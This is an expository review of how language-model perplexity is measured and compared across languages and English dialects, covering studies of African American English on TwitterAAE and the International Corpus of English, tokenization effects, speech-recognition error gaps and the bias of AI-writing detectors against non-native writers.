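Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018), in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, used speeches from the European Parliament in 21 languages. They trained separate models for each language on the same speeches and tested them on translations of the same held-out speeches. They divided each language's total loss by the length of the English version, because a text's own length depends on spelling. For example, Czech "puč" and German "Putsch" are the same word, but if a model gives both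 the same probability, German has a lower loss per character because it uses more letters. French had a lower loss than English per character of its own text, but a higher total loss.

English had the lowest loss of the 21 languages, and loss rose with the number of inflectional categories, such as cases and tenses, with a rank correlation of 0.59. When Cotterell and colleagues replaced every word with its dictionary form, the correlation disappeared. Their neural models' loss on Finnish fell from 1.05 bits per English character to 0.79, below the 0.83 for English. Inflection therefore seemed to be responsible for the higher loss, but they left open how. The endings might carry extra information, which would raise the lowest loss any model could reach, or they might be predictable in principle and the models might have failed to learn them.

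A year later much of the same team returned to the question. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, added 106 Bibles in 62 languages, which brought the total to 69 languages, and used better models. They also estimated difficulty in a new way:

loss on sentence i in language j = nᵢ × exp(dⱼ) × noise

Here nᵢ is the amount of information in the sentence's message, which is the same in every language, and dⱼ is the difficulty of the language. An increase of 0.05 in dⱼ means about 5% more bits for the same message.

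The explanation by inflection did not hold up with the new models and estimates. The correlation between a language's number of inflectional categories and its difficulty fell to about 0.1. The added languages did not cause the drop, because the team had these counts only for the original 21 and calculated the correlation on those. Finnish had become much easier to predict, which suggests that part of its earlier difficulty came from poor model fit.

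Among the Bibles, the number of different words in the training text best predicted difficulty for models that read pieces of words, while the length of the text in characters predicted it for models that read single letters. Mielke and colleagues suggest that a Bible may be too small for a model to learn all the words of a language with a large vocabulary, which would again be misfit. They do not entirely dismiss inflection, because the parliamentary languages with more inflection also had a larger number of different words.

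The study also compared translated text with text by native speakers of the same language, which resembles comparing dialects. Linguists had long suspected that translated text is simpler, and at first native sentences were about 3% harder to predict. But most of the training text was translated. When Mielke and colleagues retrained the models on equal parts of native and translated text, the difference practically disappeared, which suggests that translated text had looked inherently easier because the models were trained on more of it.

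### What carries over to dialects

Parallel texts are useful for comparing dialects, as they are for comparing languages, because they keep the message fixed. *The Dialect Tax*, for example, compares perplexity on dialect texts with perplexity on matched SAE versions.

Total loss per message is also a better measure than average loss per token. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested this with 50 small models trained on parallel text in ten languages, with five vocabulary sizes for each language. Rankings by perplexity mostly followed the number of tokens, with a rank correlation of −0.93. If a tokenizer splits a text into more tokens, the loss is averaged over more of them and perplexity falls. In one large multilingual model, Russian had the lowest perplexity of four languages even though the model had seen little Russian. Total loss on parallel sentences had no significant correlation with length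 in tokens, characters or bytes, but comparisons needed about 500 sentences to become stable.

Tokenization can distort per-token perplexity. For example, a tokenizer may split "talmbout" into several pieces, some of them easy to predict from the earlier ones. Using bits per byte does not solve the problem, because spellings of the same word can differ in length. If "dwn" and "down" have the same total loss, "dwn" has a third more bits per byte.

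Translations of the same text can still differ in style. Difficulty had a standard deviation of 0.076 across the 106 Bibles, and the standard deviation was still about 0.05 across the 11 German Bibles alone. AAE and SAE are much more alike than German and Hungarian, so the choice of translator could easily matter as much as the dialect.

Equal training is possible for dialects too, at least on a small scale. The African American-aligned part of TwitterAAE has roughly seven million words, while Cotterell and colleagues used less than a million words per language. But people who worry about dialect bias mostly want to know how a single model, trained on far more SAE than AAE, handles both, and training a separate model on each dialect would not show that. A single model can also use what it has learned from SAE to predict AAE, because the two share most of their words and grammar.

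*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on languages and concludes that performance gaps between them rarely reflect inherent difficulty. The gaps often shrink when researchers equalize how text is split up, how it is encoded and how much of it a model sees. A large difference between two dialect versions of the same message is therefore more likely to reflect a model's poor fit to one dialect. The review offers little evidence about a gap between tweets and newspaper articles, because the lowest perplexity any model could reach may also differ between them.

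Dialect grammar may also slightly change the lowest loss any model can reach. If an AAE speaker leaves out "is" half the time and nothing in the context indicates when, even a perfect model loses one bit on that choice. SAE speakers choose between "she is" and "she's", so it isn't obvious which dialect has the higher minimum loss. A simple SAE translation may also lose the information in habitual "be". *Apples to Apples?* acknowledges the same limit for languages, where total loss reflects both how well a model has learned a language and how much information the language conveys in a sentence.

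## What benchmark results on tweets and national Englishes show

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) includes the best-known measurement of a gap between AAE and white-aligned English. The benchmark compares 30 models from 12 organizations on the same tests, including one that uses TwitterAAE and another that uses a collection of national Englishes.

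### HELM's scores on tweets

Liang and colleagues scored each tweet separately, in bits per byte, and averaged the scores for each half of TwitterAAE. The best model they tested, Meta's OPT-175B, had a loss of 1.506 bits per byte on the white-aligned tweets and 2.114 on the African American-aligned ones. Every model scored above 2.0 on the African American-aligned tweets, and almost all scored below 1.9 on the white-aligned ones.

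OPT-175B's loss is 0.608 bits per byte, or 40%, higher on African American-aligned tweets than on white-aligned ones. The tweets that Dunlap and McCoy took from TwitterAAE average about 41 characters. At that length, the difference adds up to about 25 bits, so the model assigns an African American-aligned tweet a probability about 30 million times lower than a white-aligned one.

In the paper's main text, Liang and colleagues report drawing 50,000 tweets from each half, but in the appendix they report using all 830,000 and 7.3 million tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had selected. This discrepancy makes the test harder to repeat exactly, but it can hardly explain the gap, because an average over 50,000 tweets has very little random error.

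Liang and colleagues concluded that there is "a clear performance disparity" between African American and white speakers, "along the lines of historical marginalization". They also cited an argument that poor performance on AAE is harmful in itself, because it risks reinforcing a stigma that has long denied AAE speakers social opportunities. That argument is about performance on AAE, but the scores come from two sets of tweets that differ in more than dialect.

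The appendix gives an example from each half. The African American-aligned tweet is "IMA PAY OOMFS FONE BILL ,JUS KUZ I WANNA TALK TO HER". The white-aligned tweet, about a home workout program, ends "I defiantly incorporate movements from the videos when I can". In the first tweet, "ima" is a spoken form of "I'm going to" common in AAE, but "oomf" ("one of my followers") is Twitter slang, "fone" is a casual respelling, and the capitals are a matter of style. The second tweet is close to standard written English, apart from "defiantly" for "definitely". Two tweets can't represent millions, but a model's extra loss on the first could come from any of these features.

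The models that predicted tweets best were not the ones that did best on HELM's other tasks. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model and TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, were among the strongest on practical tasks such as answering questions, but both had higher loss on TwitterAAE than OPT-175B and the much smaller GPT-J. A model's loss on someone's tweets is therefore weak evidence of how useful the model would be to that person.

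### National Englishes

The International Corpus of English (ICE) allows a better-matched comparison. Research teams in different countries each collected about a million words of local English under common guidelines. About 60% is transcribed speech, including conversations, lessons, court proceedings and broadcasts, and the rest is writing, including school assignments, letters, textbooks and newspapers. If two national corpora follow this design, a difference in perplexity between them can't come from comparing one country's conversations with another's news reports.

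Linguists use ICE for the same reason. *Finding Variants for Construction-Based Dialectometry*, a 2021 study of programs that identify regional varieties from their grammar, relied on ICE's balanced design to hold register constant. It also used web pages from other countries but did not compare them directly with ICE.

Liang and colleagues tested models on nine parts of ICE and discussed four of them in detail. Loss was lowest for the United States, slightly higher for East Africa (Kenya and Tanzania), and clearly higher for India and Hong Kong. They had expected models to do worse on countries where English is mainly a second or foreign language. India and Hong Kong fit that expectation, but East Africa does not, since most Kenyans and Tanzanians also learn English as an additional language.

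The four parts are less well matched than their common design suggests. The American part contains only writing, as Magnusson and colleagues point out, while the other three include speech. A fairer test would compare only the written texts.

The files also differ in how much markup they contain. *DiaLLM*, a 2026 project that trained models on 18 parts of ICE, reports how much of each part remained after cleaning:

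| Part of ICE | Share of tokens kept after cleaning | HELM result |
|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 99.8% | Slightly worse than the US |
| United States | 63.5% | Best |
| India | 41.5% | Clearly worse |
| Hong Kong | 37.1% | Clearly worse |

The Indian and Hong Kong parts of ICE have the worst scores in HELM and also lost the most text in cleaning. Going by these shares, the Hong Kong files had about 5.1 million tokens before cleaning and the East African files about 1.1 million, although the design calls for roughly a million words in each. Liang and colleagues chose the parts of ICE with the cleanest files and removed most of the markup, but left in the tags identifying speakers. Leftover markup could therefore account for some of the gap. Four countries are too few to establish this, and Indian and Hong Kong English may also be harder for the models.

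ICE does not control for topic either. An Indian newspaper and an American one belong to the same text category, but they mention different politicians, towns and foods. If a model has seen fewer Indian names in training, it will have higher loss on the Indian newspaper even where the grammar is the same.

Loss was also slightly but consistently higher for women than for men in the parts of ICE that record speakers' gender. The common design fixes the mix of text types within each country but not within each gender, so the difference could be one of register. For example, men may have contributed more of the speeches and women more of the conversations.

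### Paloma and its rule for reading perplexity

TwitterAAE is also part of Paloma, the benchmark by Magnusson and colleagues. The first version, from 2023, covered 585 domains and included ICE. They removed ICE and another collection from the 2024 version because access restrictions kept them from redistributing the texts, which left 546 domains.

They use about the same number of tokens from each half of TwitterAAE and report the perplexities only in graphs, so there is no exact pair of values to compare with OPT-175B's.

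Paloma interprets perplexity as a measure of what a model is learning, not what it should learn. Its sources also include 4chan and Gab, where earlier researchers found a lot of hate speech. Training on such text can help a model recognize abuse, but it can also make the model more likely to produce it, so low perplexity on 4chan is not simply good. Similarly, higher perplexity on AAE tweets shows that a model fits them less well, but the claim that it should fit them better needs a separate argument.

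In the 2023 version of their paper, Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a model with lower perplexity on a dialect will make a better chatbot for people who speak it. This is plausible if the models are otherwise equal, but the paper does not test it, and HELM's results show that models can rank differently on predicting text than on performing tasks.

Paloma also shows that a single perplexity figure can hide what happens to individual words. Magnusson and colleagues compared two sizes of the open model Pythia, with about one billion and seven billion parameters. The larger model had lower perplexity in every domain. They also calculated each model's average loss across all occurrences of each entry in the models' shared vocabulary. On TwitterAAE, the smaller model had the lower average loss for 32.1% of entries, the highest share for any source. The lowest share was 8.5%, for a set of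 large websites.

The smaller model was better on 77.6% of these entries in the African American-aligned half of TwitterAAE and on 71.3% in the white-aligned half. So for some words, the larger model did better than the smaller one in white-aligned tweets but worse in African American-aligned tweets. This mostly doesn't show in overall perplexity, because about 5% of vocabulary entries account for half of the total loss. Many of the affected words are rare, which makes their averages noisy, but the smaller model was also better on about a tenth of frequent words.

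### Scores from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers that use these benchmarks often leave out the dialect comparison. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses only Paloma's seven standard sources, which exclude TwitterAAE. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) uses all 16 Paloma sources but gives one figure for each, so it combines the two halves of TwitterAAE. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives a single score for ICE, web pages, books and other text combined.

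HELM's figures describe models from 2022 or earlier, and a current model might have a larger or smaller gap on the same tweets. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) is unusual in reporting separate perplexities for AAE and SAE, but it uses paired texts rather than tweets from different people.

### What file preparation can do to a score

The HELM figures for TwitterAAE also contain a known error. When Magnusson and colleagues rebuilt the test for Paloma, they found that HELM's code had misread some characters in the files. Among other problems, it turned emojis into hexadecimal codes.

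A computer stores the emoji of a face with tears of joy as four bytes, which become the sixteen characters "\xf0\x9f\x98\x82" when written out as a code. The models in HELM had to predict codes like this one, which no one had typed, instead of the emoji themselves.

It isn't obvious whether this error raised or lowered the scores. Suppose a model's loss on the real emoji is 12 bits over four bytes, or 3 bits per byte. The written-out code might have twice the total loss, but 24 bits over sixteen bytes is only 1.5 bits per byte. If the tweet repeats the emoji, the model can copy the earlier code with almost no loss, which lowers the average further. The error would also affect the gap between the two halves if one half had more emojis than the other. Magnusson and colleagues fixed the problem but could not draw the same tweets as Liang and colleagues, so comparing the two benchmarks would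 not isolate its effect.

Preparation can matter far more than this. One Paloma model had a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection of scientific writing and 14 on another, a difference of almost 15 bits per token. The model's vocabulary has only about 50,000 entries, so giving every entry equal probability would have produced a perplexity of about 50,000, much better than the model's result on the first collection.

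A likely reason is that authors write many preprints in LaTeX, a typesetting language full of commands. Magnusson and colleagues point to LaTeX in discussing a similar spike on another set of preprints. The model had learned from filtered web pages, which contain little LaTeX. If one corpus keeps its formatting code and the other doesn't, their perplexities could differ enormously even if the same scientists wrote both.

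### Short texts and texts seen before

A model predicts the first few tokens of a text poorly because it has almost no context to base its predictions on. Liang and colleagues scored each tweet without any preceding text, and their tweets average 19 tokens, compared with 2,046 for the ICE texts. The poorly predicted first tokens therefore make up a much larger share of a tweet than of an ICE text.

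Suppose the first token of any tweet has a loss of 10 bits and each later token has a loss of 4. A five-token tweet then has a total loss of 26 bits, an average of 5.2 bits per token and a perplexity of about 37. A twenty-token tweet has a total loss of 86 bits, an average of 4.3 and a perplexity of about 20. These invented tweets differ only in length. Switching to bits per byte would not remove the effect, because the first token would still add the same loss. African American-aligned tweets are often very short, so length probably accounts for some of HELM's gap.

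*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) gives an extreme example of how much a model can learn from context. The model was trained only on artificial data, with no human language. As it read Wikipedia text in each of six languages, its loss fell from 8 bits per byte, which is pure guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. A model that reads one tweet at a time has no such chance to learn an unfamiliar spelling.

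Joining many tweets into one long text gives a model more context, so it could learn from the first "kuz" to expect another. But Magnusson and colleagues recommend scoring texts separately, because the score on joined texts reflects how quickly a model adapts as well as what it already knows. Joining texts can also make results less stable. When they scored one Pythia model on several samples of web pages, average perplexity stayed between 16.1 and 16.2 with the pages kept separate. With pages joined, it ranged from 14.7 to 20.1, perhaps because the joins cut pages off at different points.

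A model may also have seen some of the test texts during training. This contamination makes a text look easier than it is. To prevent it, Magnusson and colleagues removed every training document that shared a paragraph with Paloma's test texts. This removed at most 2.8% of the documents in any training collection. But they ignored paragraphs of fewer than 13 words, because short phrases can match by chance. The average tweet in Blodgett and colleagues' data has about nine words, so this check would skip most of TwitterAAE.

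HELM has no such filter, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about how contaminated the models are. If more of the white-aligned tweets had ended up in training data, that alone would widen the gap, though there is no direct evidence of this. The risk is easier to see with ICE, because *DiaLLM* trained its models on about 20 million tokens of the corpus. A low loss on ICE from those models would partly reflect memorization.

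### Tokens or bytes?

As with "She a teacher", the number of tokens affects perplexity even when the total loss stays the same. A total loss of 12 nats (the natural-log equivalent of bits) gives a perplexity of e³, or 20.1, over four tokens but e², or 7.4, over six.

Differences between tokenizers can reverse a comparison between models. *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) compared a model trained only on Telugu with one trained on four South Indian languages. The multilingual model had the lower perplexity on Telugu text, 39.7 against 42.3, but its tokenizer cuts Telugu into shorter pieces, and each piece is easier to predict. The Telugu-only model had the lower bits per byte, 0.373 against 0.409.

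Tokenizers also split national varieties of English differently. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, a 2026 study, compared matched British and American word forms. With most of the tokenizers, the British spellings needed about 3% to 5% more tokens. Where the two varieties use different words for the same thing, the difference reached 19%. At equal total loss, the British forms would therefore have lower per-token perplexity.

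Bits per byte avoids this problem. It is related to perplexity by:

bits per byte = log₂(perplexity) ÷ (average bytes per token)

One model in *Dual Attention Residuals* had a perplexity of 21.6 on Paloma, which is 4.43 bits per token. Its tokens averaged about 4.3 bytes, so it scored 1.03 bits per byte. Some papers instead report byte-level perplexity, which is 2 raised to the number of bits per byte. *zip2zip* (2025), which proposes a tokenizer that adapts to the text, uses this measure because per-token perplexities aren't comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

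Bits per byte still depends slightly on the tokenizer. A model could produce the word "raining" from "rain" and "ing" or from "ra", "in" and "ing", but the score counts only the division the tokenizer uses. According to research that Magnusson and colleagues cite, counting every possible division typically changes the result by less than 0.5%.

The more serious problem for dialect research is spelling, as with "dwn" and "down". If a model assigns "phone" and "fone" the same probability, with a total loss of 10 bits on each, the loss per byte is 2.0 bits for "phone" and 2.5 for "fone", which makes "fone" look harder. But if the tokenizer keeps "phone" whole and splits "fone" into two pieces, the average loss per token is 10 bits for "phone" and 5 for "fone", so perplexity makes "fone" look much easier.

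Shorter spellings can't plausibly explain all of HELM's gap. If OPT-175B's total loss were the same on an AAE message as on its SAE equivalent, the AAE version would have to be almost 30% shorter in bytes to raise the score from 1.506 to 2.114. Respellings such as "fone" and "jus" save only one letter each, and many words in a tweet have no shorter form.

Converting HELM's gap to a perplexity gap also requires knowing how many bytes an average token has in each half. If tokens averaged three bytes in both halves, OPT-175B's perplexity would be about 23 on the white-aligned tweets and 81 on the African American-aligned tweets. But if nonstandard spellings reduced the average to 2.5 bytes in the African American-aligned half, perplexity on that half would be 39. The ratio between the halves would fall from 3.5 to 1.7 with no change in the scores that Liang and colleagues reported.

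Bytes are even less suitable for comparing languages with different writing systems. A letter usually takes one byte in English, two in Arabic and three in Hindi. This rarely matters when comparing dialects of English, although an emoji takes four bytes or more, and a curly apostrophe takes three, compared with one for a straight apostrophe.

The best unit therefore depends on what stays the same in a comparison:

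| Comparison | Suitable unit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the same tokenizer on the same text | Perplexity | Every model has the same number of tokens |
| Models with different tokenizers on the same text | Bits per byte | The number of bytes is the same for every model |
| One model on two dialect versions of a message | Total log loss per message | The numbers of tokens and bytes can both change with the spelling |
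| One model on two unrelated corpora | Bits per byte and perplexity, along with text length and bytes per token | Neither unit corrects for differences in content, length or spelling |
| Languages in different writing systems | Total log loss on translations | Characters differ in their number of bytes |

Bits per byte was a good choice for ranking HELM's 30 models on the same tweets, but it doesn't make scores on the two halves of TwitterAAE comparable, because the halves contain different messages.

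## Studies in which the choice of comparison texts changed the result

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) compared transcribed interviews and found that three language models had lower perplexity on the words of black speakers than on those of white speakers. Two years later, HELM reported a gap in the opposite direction, with higher loss on African American-aligned tweets.

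### Lower perplexity for black speakers

Koenecke and colleagues audited commercial programs that turn speech into text. The 73 black speakers came from CORAAL interviews in Princeville (a small town in North Carolina), Washington, D.C., and Rochester, New York. The 42 white speakers came from a separate interview project, Voices of California, and were recorded in Sacramento and rural Humboldt County. The researchers extracted snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke, and matched them between the two projects on the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. This left 2,141 snippets from each project, 19.8 hours in all.

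They then calculated perplexity on human transcripts of the snippets, using three language models that were public at the time:

| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | White speakers' perplexity relative to black speakers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 115 | 153 | 1.33 |
| GPT | 52 | 68 | 1.31 |
| GPT-2 | 45 | 55 | 1.22 |

All three models had higher perplexity on white Californians' speech than on black speakers' speech, but Koenecke and colleagues did not conclude that the models were biased against white Californians. They were surprised by the result, because the same models did worse on a well-known feature of AAE grammar. They took five phrases in which black speakers had left out the copula, put it back in, and compared GPT-2's perplexity on the two versions. Perplexity was higher on the speaker's own wording for all five phrases.

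The table below shows these perplexities and a rough estimate of total loss. The estimate counts each word, and each contracted "'s" or "'re", as one token. It leaves out the first token, as the study's formula does.

| Phrase, with the omitted copula in parentheses | AAE perplexity | Standard perplexity | AAE total, bits | Standard total, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He('s) a pastor. | 305 | 67 | 16.5 | 18.2 |
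| We('re) going to the arc. | 190 | 88 | 30.3 | 32.3 |
| We('re) able to fight for the cause. | 54 | 51 | 34.5 | 39.7 |
| Where (are) they from? | 570 | 20 | 18.3 | 13.0 |
| Have you decided what you('re) going to sing? | 106 | 25 | 47.1 | 37.2 |

Only the two questions have a higher total loss in AAE. In the three statements, the standard version has a slightly higher total because the model also has to predict the copula. As with "She a teacher", part of the high perplexity of "He a pastor" comes from averaging over fewer tokens. Totals tend to be lower for shorter phrases, and counting the final punctuation would change them slightly, so five phrases are not enough to determine the size of the penalty. Larger sets of paired sentences are better for that.

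### How both results can be true

Both results can be true because AAE grammar was rare in the snippets. A linguist coded 150 of the black speakers' snippets for features of AAE and found an average of 0.5 grammatical features per snippet. The snippets averaged 47 words, so a grammatical feature appeared about once every 94 words. Pronunciation features were seven times as common, but most of them are lost when a transcript uses standard spelling.

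GPT-2's perplexities of 45 and 55 differ by about 0.29 bits per token, in the black speakers' favor. If each word counts as one token, each grammatical feature would have to add about 27 bits to cancel that difference. The largest increase among the five phrases is about 10 bits. So a model can have a penalty for copula absence and still have lower perplexity on the interviews as a whole.

The rest of the black speakers' text was easier to predict. Koenecke and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a smaller vocabulary, which generally lowers perplexity. The black speakers used 5,651 different words and the white speakers 6,280, although the black speakers said slightly more words in total (about 104,000 against 99,000).

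A second calculation supports this account. Koenecke and colleagues imagined a model that ignores context and gives each word its actual frequency in the transcripts of the group being tested. Its perplexity would be 386 for the black speakers and 452 for the white speakers, a ratio of 1.17. Because the model uses each group's own word frequencies, unfamiliarity with either group's words can't explain the difference. The difference is some evidence that the white speakers' transcripts had a higher entropy floor, though context could narrow or widen it.

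A smaller vocabulary in these snippets is not evidence that AAE has a smaller vocabulary, because the interviews may have covered different topics. The two projects had different interviewers in different places, and the snippets were not matched by topic. If one interviewer asked everyone about school and family while another let people talk about their jobs, the second set of interviews would probably contain more distinct words, whatever the dialect.

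The way the transcripts were prepared may also have lowered their perplexity. To count recognition errors fairly, Koenecke and colleagues standardized spellings before comparing transcripts, changing "aks" to "ask", "gonna" to "going to" and "tryna" to "trying to". They also removed expletives and fillers such as "um". If they used the cleaned transcripts to calculate perplexity, as seems likely, the text lacked some of the spellings that raise loss on tweets.

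Other researchers can't easily check how much any of this matters. The code for *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* comes with the CORAAL transcripts, but privacy constraints limit the Voices of California data to error rates, so others could run a newer model only on the black speakers' half of the data.

### What the perplexities contribute to the argument about speech recognition

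The study's main finding was that the average word error rate across programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft was 0.35 for black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Word error rate is the number of words that a program substitutes, deletes or inserts, divided by the number of words in the human transcript.

Programs of this kind generally combined an acoustic model, which relates sounds to possible words, with a language model, which favors likely sequences of words. Koenecke and colleagues tested which of the two was responsible. They first checked vocabulary. Google's program, for example, included at least 98.7% of the words that black speakers used and 98.6% of those that white speakers used. Judging by perplexity, the black speakers' sentences should, if anything, have been easier to predict. They concluded that the problem lay mainly in the acoustic models, probably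 because developers had trained them on too little speech by black people.

The perplexities only weakly support this conclusion. The companies' own language models were not available, so the perplexities come from three public models instead. Low average perplexity also doesn't rule out errors where dialect grammar occurs. A language model that strongly favors "he's a pastor" could lead a program to insert a copula that the speaker left out.

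A better argument is that dialect grammar is rare. With one grammatical feature in 94 words, the error rate would rise by about 0.01 if each feature caused one wrong word. The gap between the two groups was 0.16, so each feature would have to cause far more errors for grammar to account for much of it.

The best evidence comes from error rates rather than perplexity. Koenecke and colleagues found 206 pairs of identical short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", with one phrase in each pair spoken by a black speaker and the other by a white speaker of the same gender and similar age. Averaged over the five programs, the error rate was about 0.19 for the black speakers and 0.10 for the white speakers. Because the words were identical, differences in vocabulary or grammar within the phrase can't explain the gap. But phrases that both groups use are unlikely to contain much AAE grammar,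 so this test can't show how the programs handle phrases like "he a pastor".

Later summaries have sometimes gone further than the evidence. *Uneven success*, a lecture on speech recognition (Wassink, 2021), summarizes the perplexity result as "Language model not prone to bias", which doesn't follow from lower perplexity on one set of interviews. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) names acoustic modeling as the primary source of bias, which is reasonable for these programs, given the identical phrases.

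Wassink's own study had a comparison group from the same region. It tested a Microsoft program on 16 speakers from four ethnic groups in Washington State. They all did the same kinds of task, including reading the same fable aloud, which controls for word choice in a way that matching speakers on age and gender cannot. The program made 3.6 errors per 100 words for African American speakers and 1.6 for white speakers, counting the types of error Wassink coded. There were only three African American and four white speakers, too few to tell much about the size of the gap, and Wassink lists no significant difference between the two groups.

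### Confounding by provenance

The choice of black speakers affected the result, as did the choice of white speakers. In the Koenecke study, the median error rate for black speakers was 0.38 in Princeville and 0.31 in Washington but only 0.20 in Rochester, close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento. A study that compared only Rochester with Sacramento would have found a gap of just 0.02. Koenecke and colleagues attributed the pattern partly to dialect, because speakers in Princeville used about four times as many AAE features per word as those in Rochester.

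But the Princeville interviews also differed in that CORAAL's fieldworkers recorded them on cassette, in 2004, whereas all the other interviews in the comparison were digital. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, asked whether this difference in equipment could explain some of the errors. They call the problem "confounding by provenance". Recording quality affects the error rate and varies between places where people speak differently, but it is not part of the relationship between dialect and errors that researchers want to measure.

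Researchers tested Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognition model, on all seven parts of the 2021 release of CORAAL. Its error rate on short utterances from Princeville was 56%, about twice its rate on either of the two Georgia communities. To see how the recording affected the result within the same community, they also tested Whisper on 316 utterances by black residents in a documentary about Princeville. Professionals had recorded these with good equipment, and Whisper's error rate on them was 29.31%.

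The equipment may not explain the whole difference. People speaking for a documentary may choose their words more carefully, and filmmakers keep the clips that are easy to follow. How the recordings were cut up also mattered. When Li and colleagues gave Whisper the full Princeville interviews, including the interviewers' speech, its error rate was 33.16%, not far above the rate for the film. The 56% may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of transcribing short clips without context.

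Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on CORAAL. Its average error rate fell from 34.35% to 27.15% on unseen CORAAL utterances but rose from 29.31% to 82.07% on the Princeville film. Training that mainly taught the model AAE should have helped with the film too, so the model may instead have adapted to CORAAL's recordings and transcription habits.

Language also differed between the communities, and perplexity was useful here because it depends only on the transcripts. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on each of the seven parts of CORAAL and tested it on the other six. Two of the parts, Washington A and Washington B, come from different periods. The models predict one character at a time, so their perplexities are much lower than those of models that predict words or pieces of words.

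| Tested on | Atlanta model | Washington A model | Washington B model | Lower East Side model | Princeville model | Rochester model | Valdosta model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | – | 8.72 | 8.00 | 9.07 | 8.71 | 8.38 | 8.28 |
| Washington A | 8.42 | – | 8.06 | 8.46 | 7.39 | 8.52 | 7.65 |
| Washington B | 8.44 | 8.37 | – | 8.19 | 7.89 | 8.44 | 7.84 |
| Lower East Side, New York | 7.83 | 6.72 | 6.85 | – | 6.75 | 6.87 | 6.90 |
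| Princeville | 10.11 | 10.59 | 13.78 | 9.65 | – | 11.22 | 9.01 |
| Rochester | 7.86 | 7.34 | 7.91 | 7.42 | 7.26 | – | 7.02 |
| Valdosta, Georgia | 8.90 | 8.91 | 10.72 | 8.83 | 8.14 | 9.35 | – |

Every model trained on transcripts from other places had its highest perplexity on the Princeville transcripts, where the average was 10.7, compared with 7.0 for the Lower East Side. All of these models were trained only on interviews with African Americans, so a sizable gap can appear without any SAE in the training data or the comparison.

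Li and colleagues read the Princeville figures as a sign that people there speak differently from people in the other communities. But the model trained on Princeville had the lowest perplexity of any model on Washington A and Valdosta, and close to the lowest on the Lower East Side. If Princeville's language were simply very different from the other communities', its model should have predicted their transcripts poorly too. Another possibility is that Princeville's transcripts are more varied, which would make them both harder to predict and better training material. The published table leaves out each model's score on its own community, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

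Princeville therefore combines distinctive transcripts, many AAE features and cassette recordings, so a comparison between sites can't show that any one of these factors caused the extra recognition errors.

The use of cassettes affects the conclusion about acoustic models, because an acoustic model receives tape noise along with the speaker's pronunciation. In the Koenecke study, 21 of the 73 black speakers came from Princeville, where interviews were recorded on cassette, while all the white speakers were recorded digitally. Comparing identical phrases does not remove this difference. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged the cassettes but thought them unlikely to affect the main results. The Washington interviews partly support this view, since they were digital and still had a much higher error rate than the Californian ones.

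### When low perplexity harms the writer

Research on detectors of AI-generated writing raised a similar dispute about comparison texts, but in this case low perplexity rather than high can harm the writer. Chatbots tend to produce words that have high probability under language models, so many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote the text. A student whose essay is easy to predict may be accused of cheating.

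Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven popular detectors on essays written by humans. They used 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders from a public collection. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

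The two sets differ in more than whether the writers were native speakers. The writers were probably of different ages and answered different questions, and the researchers obtained the essays in different ways. People may also have posted essays on the forum because the essays were good models for the test, so the forum essays could be more conventional than typical answers.

A second experiment avoids some of these problems by changing the wording of the same essays. Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the share flagged as AI-written fell to 11.77%, even though an AI had now edited them. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, perplexity fell and the share flagged rose from 5.19% to 56.65%. This is good evidence that simple wording can trigger the detectors. But the experiment does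 not show how much simpler non-native writing is than native writing when both groups do the same task.

To compare native and non-native speakers on the same kind of text, researchers need essays by both groups from one examination. Jiang and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, which develops the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, published such a study in 2024. *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025) describes its design. The team used 10,000 essays by GRE test takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT, all written in response to the same pool of 50 tasks. They trained detectors to tell the two apart using measures of grammar and style together with perplexity under GPT-2. The best detector was almost 100% accurate on essays not used in training, and the team found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

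Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, contrasts this large dataset with the small one from 2023 and argues against banning detectors. But the source of the essays and the detector matter more than sample size, since a gap between 61% and 5% is far too large to be chance, even with 179 essays. The 2023 study tested general-purpose tools, while ETS trained its own on the examination in question. A detector that makes almost no mistakes can also show only a small difference in error rates between groups. The ETS result therefore doesn't show that the seven tools Liang and colleagues tested are unbiased, and Hao warns that detectors may still have unequal error rates for second-language writers.

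A later ETS experiment by Zu and colleagues, which used essays from a standardized test of English proficiency, suggests how much a detector's training essays matter. The simpler detectors, which used GPT-2 perplexity as one of eleven features, wrongly flagged between 14 and 41 of 1,000 human essays. The experiment had no comparison group of native speakers, but these rates (1.4% to 4.1%) are far below 61%. A detector trained on what test takers normally write need not classify every predictable essay as machine-written.

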